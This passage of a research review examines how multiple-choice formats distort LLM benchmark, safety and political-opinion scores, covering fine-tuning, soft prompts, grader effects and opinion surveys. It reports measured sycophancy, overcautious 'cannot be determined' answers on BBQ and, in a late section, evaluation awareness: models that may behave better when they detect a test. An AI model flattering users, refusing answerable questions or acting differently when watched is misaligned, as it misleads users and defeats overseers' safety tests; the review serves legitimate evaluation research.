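| Letters, after SWAG | 35.3% | 52.8% | 57.3% | 67% | 15% |
| Letters, after both | 57.9% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 100% | 85% |

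Before fine-tuning, the lettered scores were close to chance everywhere, and solved examples in the prompt did not help. After fine-tuning on both datasets, the model did much better with letters, and its lettered score on ARC-Easy rose steadily from one checkpoint to the next. The ordinary methods showed little progress over the same period, so the lettered scores after fine-tuning are more useful to a developer choosing between training runs.

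PIQA was an exception, where cloze scoring still gave the better result. Bunn and colleagues also conclude that the skill transfers poorly from four options to ten. This is true after training on SWAG, but after training on SciQ the model scored 99% with ten colours, so the choice of practice data may matter more than the number of options.

That choice is also the main weakness of the method. The ARC-Easy score was 23 points higher after practice on science questions than after practice on everyday situations. Some of that difference could come from scientific knowledge or familiarity with the style of question rather than from learning the format. Scores also kept rising up to 50,000 SWAG examples, whereas earlier experiments found that a model could learn which labels are permitted from very few. Linking letters to options may need more practice than writing a letter, but longer practice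 also gives the model more chance to learn things besides the format.

*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) limits what the model can learn by training only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the question, where a written instruction would go. The model itself stays unchanged. In a blog post on the method, Erkan explains that they train 10 vectors for 80 steps on the benchmark's training questions, which takes about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. The vectors contain about 0.0006% as many numbers as the model.

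The researchers measured format and knowledge separately. On multiple-choice tasks, they counted the format as correct if the model's reply exactly matched one of the options, and the knowledge as correct if the model assigned the right option the highest probability. On open questions, another language model judged both. Format accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%, taking only about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat.

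In one example, a base model correctly worked out that a girl had 16 seashells, then repeated the question and gave wrong answers until the scorer could no longer find the right one. With a soft prompt, the model showed its working, wrote 16 in the required form and stopped. Erkan also reports that the rankings of base models matched those of their post-trained versions more closely with soft prompts than with ordinary prompting. But ordinary prompting was a weak baseline, because many of its scores were near zero and the software broke ties alphabetically.

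The flat knowledge score is stronger evidence of a pure format effect than Bunn and colleagues provide, although it depends on the measure of knowledge being sound. Soft prompts also address a narrower problem than equal fine-tuning does. They can help a model put an answer it has learned into the right format, but they are not meant to make up for another model's training on hundreds of thousands of maths problems.

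### Between base and instruct

Practice can also go too far for some tasks. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, studied models partway between the base and instruct versions, using a method called partial adaptation. It needs no training, only the parameters of both versions:

W(λ) = W_base + λ × (W_instruct − W_base)

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the instruct model. At 0.5, every parameter is halfway between the two. The researchers varied λ in steps of one eighth on 18 open-weight models and averaged the scores on 21 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, classification and finding answers in a text. All prompts contained solved examples. The last column shows how the best setting changed the model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with the instruct version.

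| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | Best λ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 6/8 | −4.4 |

All 18 models did best on these tasks at less than full instruction-tuning strength, and 17 did best as a mixture of their base and instruct versions. Half of the instruct models scored lower than their base models. A model's place in a ranking can therefore depend on how strongly its developer tuned it for conversation. For example, the instruct version of Llama 3 8B scores almost 3 points lower than that of OLMo 2 13B, but the two models' best mixtures score about the same.

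Many of the gains are small, and İrsoy and colleagues used the same scores to choose the best of nine settings and to report its results, which makes the best result look slightly too good. The consistent pattern across models is harder to attribute to chance, but it does not show why mixtures do better. The researchers suggest that full tuning may make answers too chatty or weaken knowledge from pretraining, but averaging two sets of parameters might also help for unrelated reasons.

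Better few-shot scores usually came with worse chat quality, but for some large models the drop was slight. At a λ of 5/8, Llama 2 70B scored a relative 5.9% higher than the instruct version on the few-shot tasks, while its win rate fell by at most 1%.

### Whether format skill should count

The case for removing format skill from a score is strongest when the score is supposed to measure knowledge. Two models that know the same amount about law should get equal marks on a law test, even if only one has seen thousands of questions with lettered answers. Removing format skill also makes sense for a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own task. The company can teach the model any format it needs, so it gains nothing from a model's earlier practice on MMLU's layout.

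People who use a model as released, however, need it to answer in the form they ask for. For *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, researchers told 19 instruction-tuned open models to put a letter inside answer tags and evaluated their ability to give the correct answer in that form. They acknowledge that this may mix knowledge with instruction following, but call instruction following "a minimal requirement for modern LLMs".

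This is a good argument for counting the general ability to follow instructions, but a weaker one for rewarding practice on one layout. In an experiment described earlier, practice on multiple-choice questions alone raised GLM4-9B's score on such questions but not on open ones, a gain that few users would have noticed. A lead that persists when evaluators change the labels, wording and question type is much more likely to matter in ordinary use.

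Equal fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because it scores a model on what it could do after training that most users will never carry out. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside ordinary testing. A model that ranks high without fine-tuning but low after it may still be a good choice for a user, but a developer who wants a model to adapt should probably choose another.

### Cost and missing practice data

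Ordinary testing requires only running a model, whereas equal fine-tuning requires training it first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to fine-tune their models and about 400 hours to test them. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each combination of model and benchmark, and kept one fine-tuned model per combination, for a total of 1,464. They trained only a small number of parameters in each model to reduce computation, but still had to leave out models with more than 14 billion parameters. They note that evaluators could save some computation by running fewer benchmarks, since rankings from different benchmarks agree more closely after equal fine-tuning.

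A lack of suitable practice data can be a bigger obstacle than cost. Zhang and colleagues could consider only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and many newer benchmarks have no training set. Evaluators can borrow questions from similar tests, but the MMLU-Pro results suggest that even a different number of answer options can make the adjustment less effective. If a developer has trained on a large private collection of similar questions, outsiders may have nothing comparable to train the other models on.

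Fine-tuning can also make models less accurate. This happened to several of the newer models in the 56-model study, including Qwen 2 and Llama 3 8B, at the standard learning rate, and the researchers had to use a lower one. The risk may be greater for current models that reason before they answer, because practice data that gives only a letter as the response could teach them to skip the reasoning. Evaluators would need practice data with good worked solutions, which are much harder to find than answer keys.

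## Multiple-choice measurements of safety and opinions

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and almost every question has a correct answer. Researchers also use multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes, flatters its users or favours one political side. The answer format can distort these results too, often in ways that are harder to notice.

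### Why these tests use fixed options

A model may answer an open question about immigration with a refusal, historical background or arguments for both sides, and someone then has to decide what position the reply takes. Surveys of people avoid this problem by offering a fixed list of answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave language models the same lists so they could compare the models' answers directly with those of the American public. Fixed options also let a program mark safety tests cheaply and consistently.

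A score below chance on a knowledge test can reveal a format problem, but opinion surveys have no answer key to score against. If a model picks option A because it prefers the letter A, the result looks like an opinion. If the first option is always "strongly disagree", a model that prefers first options will seem to disagree with every statement in the survey.

Refusals also mean something different in these tests than on MMLU, where a refusal is a failure to answer. On a safety test, a refusal may be the right response, and on a political question it shows the response users would get. Forcing the model to choose an option hides refusals, and first-token scoring can record a letter even when the model would refuse, as Wang and colleagues found with Llama 2.

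### The same questions with and without options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested five models on 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The models included the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. Three sets of questions concerned safety:

- BBQ (60 questions) tests social bias. A passage might mention a young and an old job applicant and ask which one struggled with a computer. Sometimes the passage gives the answer, and sometimes the right answer is that nobody can tell.
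- The sycophancy test (70 questions) checks whether a model tells users what they want to hear. The user expresses a strong opinion before asking for the model's view.
- TruthfulQA (30 questions) covers common misconceptions.

For comparison, Gringras added 50 MMLU questions and 10 factual questions about AI. Each model answered both versions directly and through a program that collected three answers and had the model combine them. This gave 4,400 results. The two methods produced almost the same totals, so the table pools their results.

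| Test | With options | Open answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the answer options raised scores on all three safety tests but lowered MMLU accuracy by 9.2 points. Part of the MMLU drop came from questions that made little sense without their options. When Gringras excluded three questions whose wording referred to the options, the drop in the direct runs shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0.

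On BBQ, most of the difference came from the 28 questions whose passages gave the answer. Models got 91.1% of these right with options and 99.3% without. A wrong choice on these questions may reflect overcaution rather than prejudice, because a model might choose "cannot be determined" even when the passage is clear.

The effect on sycophancy varied greatly between models. Here a higher score means less sycophancy:

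| Model | With options | Open answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |

GPT-5.2 was 15 points ahead of Opus 4.6 when the questions included answer options and 15 points behind without them. Gringras suggests that the multiple-choice version may encourage sycophancy because it shows the model the flattering answer, but the experiment did not test this.

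### The change of grader

Gringras changed the grader along with the format. A program extracted the letters from the multiple-choice replies, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended answers. A lenient judge could make the open-ended answers look safer even if the models behaved the same way in both formats.

On the sycophancy test, 66.3% of the multiple-choice answers were sycophantic. If the open answers were equally sycophantic, the judge would have had to pass about 30% of the sycophantic ones to produce the whole difference between the formats, which would be a high error rate for a capable judge. On BBQ, wrongly passing 29 of the 600 open answers would produce the whole difference. A language model audited 30 of these BBQ answers and found no lenient judgements, but a random sample of that size would miss all 29 errors about one time in five.

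The questions about AI were meant as a control, because the same judge marked the open answers and the scores barely differed. But with only ten questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points.

In another experiment, Gringras kept the grader the same. A program split each question into parts and sent them to separate copies of the model, most of which never saw the options. A final copy saw the whole question and chose a letter. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, DeepSeek V3.2 gave 162 safe or correct answers when asked directly and 101 through this program. When every copy received the options and a note to consider them, it gave 141. This change recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models, but none for Llama 4.

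Options can therefore affect a safety score even when the grader stays the same, although the added note may also have helped. Hiding the options from most copies lowered scores in this experiment, whereas removing them altogether had raised scores in the format comparison. An evaluator can't estimate how safe a model's open answers would be by adding a few points to its multiple-choice score.

The choice of grader also affects refusal counts. In Gringras's main study, replacing the language-model judge with a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

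### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in polls by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. They gave them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read the probabilities of the answer letters. They set the "refused" option aside, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, and compared the result with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options:

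alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount", the first two of four options. A model that always chooses "a fair amount" has a W of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83. One that always chooses the fourth option, "not at all", has a W of 2.5 and an alignment of 0.17.

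The base model davinci, a version of GPT-3, matched people of different political views about equally well, with alignment between 0.768 and 0.792. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, alignment ranged from 0.661 with very conservative people to 0.721 with liberals. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that such training had moved models towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy people.

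### Option order and near-random answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offered a simpler explanation for many such results. They gave 43 base and instruct models 25 questions from a US census survey, using the same scoring method but many different option orders. They measured the preference for the letter A as:

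A-bias = average probability of A over all orders − 1 / number of options

All the models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A, and it was about as strong in instruct models as in base models. The base models' answer probabilities, averaged over the different answer orders, were almost even on every question. For instance, most people in the census data had not given birth in the previous year, but the base models gave yes and no almost equal probability.

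Instruct models' answers varied more from question to question but were usually still closer to an even split than to the census data. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model with evenly spread answers will seem most similar to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. In the Pew polls, these included people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found to match base models best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift after human feedback could also be an artefact of option order and labels, but Santurkar and colleagues had tried different orders and reported that their findings held.

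Later studies confirm that option order matters for newer open-weight models. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had instruct and reasoning models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how particular people would answer political surveys. They reversed the options, switched between letters and full text, and measured whether the answers stayed the same. The table shows Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

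| Method | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Output restricted to a valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free answer, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For the larger models, restricting the output to a valid option worked almost as well as classifying free answers, so much of the instability came from first-token scoring rather than from the fixed options. Option order still has to be controlled, because reversing the response scale in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) moved average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the models tended to choose later options.

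### Socially desirable answers

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared five base and six instruct models, all open-weight, with human respondents. The models and the humans rated short descriptions of people, for example by how fair a worker's wage was, while the researchers varied details such as gender and nationality. This partly hides the purpose of the survey, so humans feel less pressure to give acceptable answers.

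The base models gave far more invalid answers, often writing text without a rating or listing several options. The instruct models usually gave a rating, but tended to favour marginalised groups, sometimes reversing the bias in the human answers. For example, some rated people from Syria as socially closer than people from Poland or Ukraine, whereas the human respondents were biased against people from mostly Muslim countries.

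Biases against marginalised groups still appeared in less explicit tests. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a group triggers socially desirable answers that models learned in post-training. If so, an instruct model's favourable ratings may be weak evidence of how it treats the same people when the prompt doesn't draw attention to their background.

### Forced choices on political questions

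The Political Compass Test asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 propositions, with no neutral option. It places them on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to ten instruct models, six of them open-weight. When the prompt listed the options without insisting on a choice, Llama 2 7B gave a valid answer only 6.5% of the time, and Mistral 7B v0.1 did so 75.8% of the time. The researchers checked 100 of the invalid replies, and in 95 of them the model wrote that it could not express an opinion.

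They then told Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to take a clear side, either by choosing an option or by writing free text, such as a blog post. On 23 of the 62 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, the model usually agreed in multiple choice and disagreed in free text. Neither model showed the opposite change on any proposition.

Grading errors are an unlikely explanation, because the model that classified the free answers matched human labels at least 99% of the time. The one-way pattern suggests that the format changed the models' general tendency to agree or disagree. It does not show which format, if either, better measures any underlying political views the models have.

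Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, repeated the test with eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 instruct models. They used 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels and option order for each model and numerical precision. They calculate that a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score +4.36 on a social scale from −10 to 10 and look clearly authoritarian. Averaging over reversed orders brings this score to zero, which makes the model look centrist even though its answers don't depend on the propositions.

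That is probably why Gemma 3 1B appeared near the centre. Its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction exactly half the time, as expected by chance. Gemma 3 27B's answers did so about 70% of the time on both scales. Larger instruct models can therefore have a consistent political lean, although their exact position changes with the prompt.

Letting the models write an answer before classifying it moved their positions by about 0.7 points on each scale. With only 12 matching prompts per model, this difference could be due to chance. Qwen models shifted more, by 1.9 and 1.5 points, when they reasoned first.

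Free-form answers also depend on wording. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in both formats. Swapping politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

Some findings stay the same when models can reason before answering. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), seven post-trained models chose between two options on geopolitical questions, first immediately and then after a sentence or two of reasoning. Six models kept the same direction of preference, and the seventh was nearly neutral both times. But the models still had to finish with A or B, so the experiment did not test what happens without options.

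The opinions a model appears to hold also depend on the kind of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models looked left-leaning on an abstract Swiss policy questionnaire but closer to centrist parties when they voted on actual referendums.

### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its safety score will be too high. Some researchers look for this ability by training probes on the model's hidden states to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user messages. But benchmark questions often have lettered options or another fixed layout, which user messages rarely have, so a probe could succeed by detecting only the layout.

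Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by having another language model rewrite user messages in benchmark format. She used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as the tests in conversational format. The table shows how often two kinds of probe classified each prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and user messages | Trained on all four types |
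|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A standard probe classified almost all the rewritten user messages as tests. Making the messages more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was evidently responding to the layout.

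The second probe's success is harder to interpret. The probe was trained on examples from the same four sources as the test prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The opening line of a dialogue, on its own, also hardly looks like a test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test.

These results weaken the evidence from probes, but models may still be able to recognise tests. Devbunova cites a study in which leading models, when asked directly, distinguished tests from real use well above chance (AUROC of about 0.83). Her own experiment did not measure whether Llama behaved differently when given a question in benchmark format.

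### What a multiple-choice safety score can support

If an open-weight instruct model scores 94% on BBQ, it chose the right option on 94% of the questions with the prompt, option order and scoring rule used. The score alone does not show how often the model would write something prejudiced, or whether it is less biased than a model that scored 92%.

The most useful further test would be to ask the same questions without options and have the same people grade both sets of answers. The evaluator could ask for one-sentence answers in both formats and replace any letter with the option's text, so that graders could not easily tell which format they were grading. Graders should put refusals and unreadable replies in separate categories. The multiple-choice version should use several option orders. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can also check how much probability the model assigns to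 the answer letters.

A model that did well in both formats would probably also answer similar questions from users without relying on stereotypes, but it could still rely on them when writing a job reference or a short story. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models on the tasks people will use them for, and limiting claims about the models' values to those settings.
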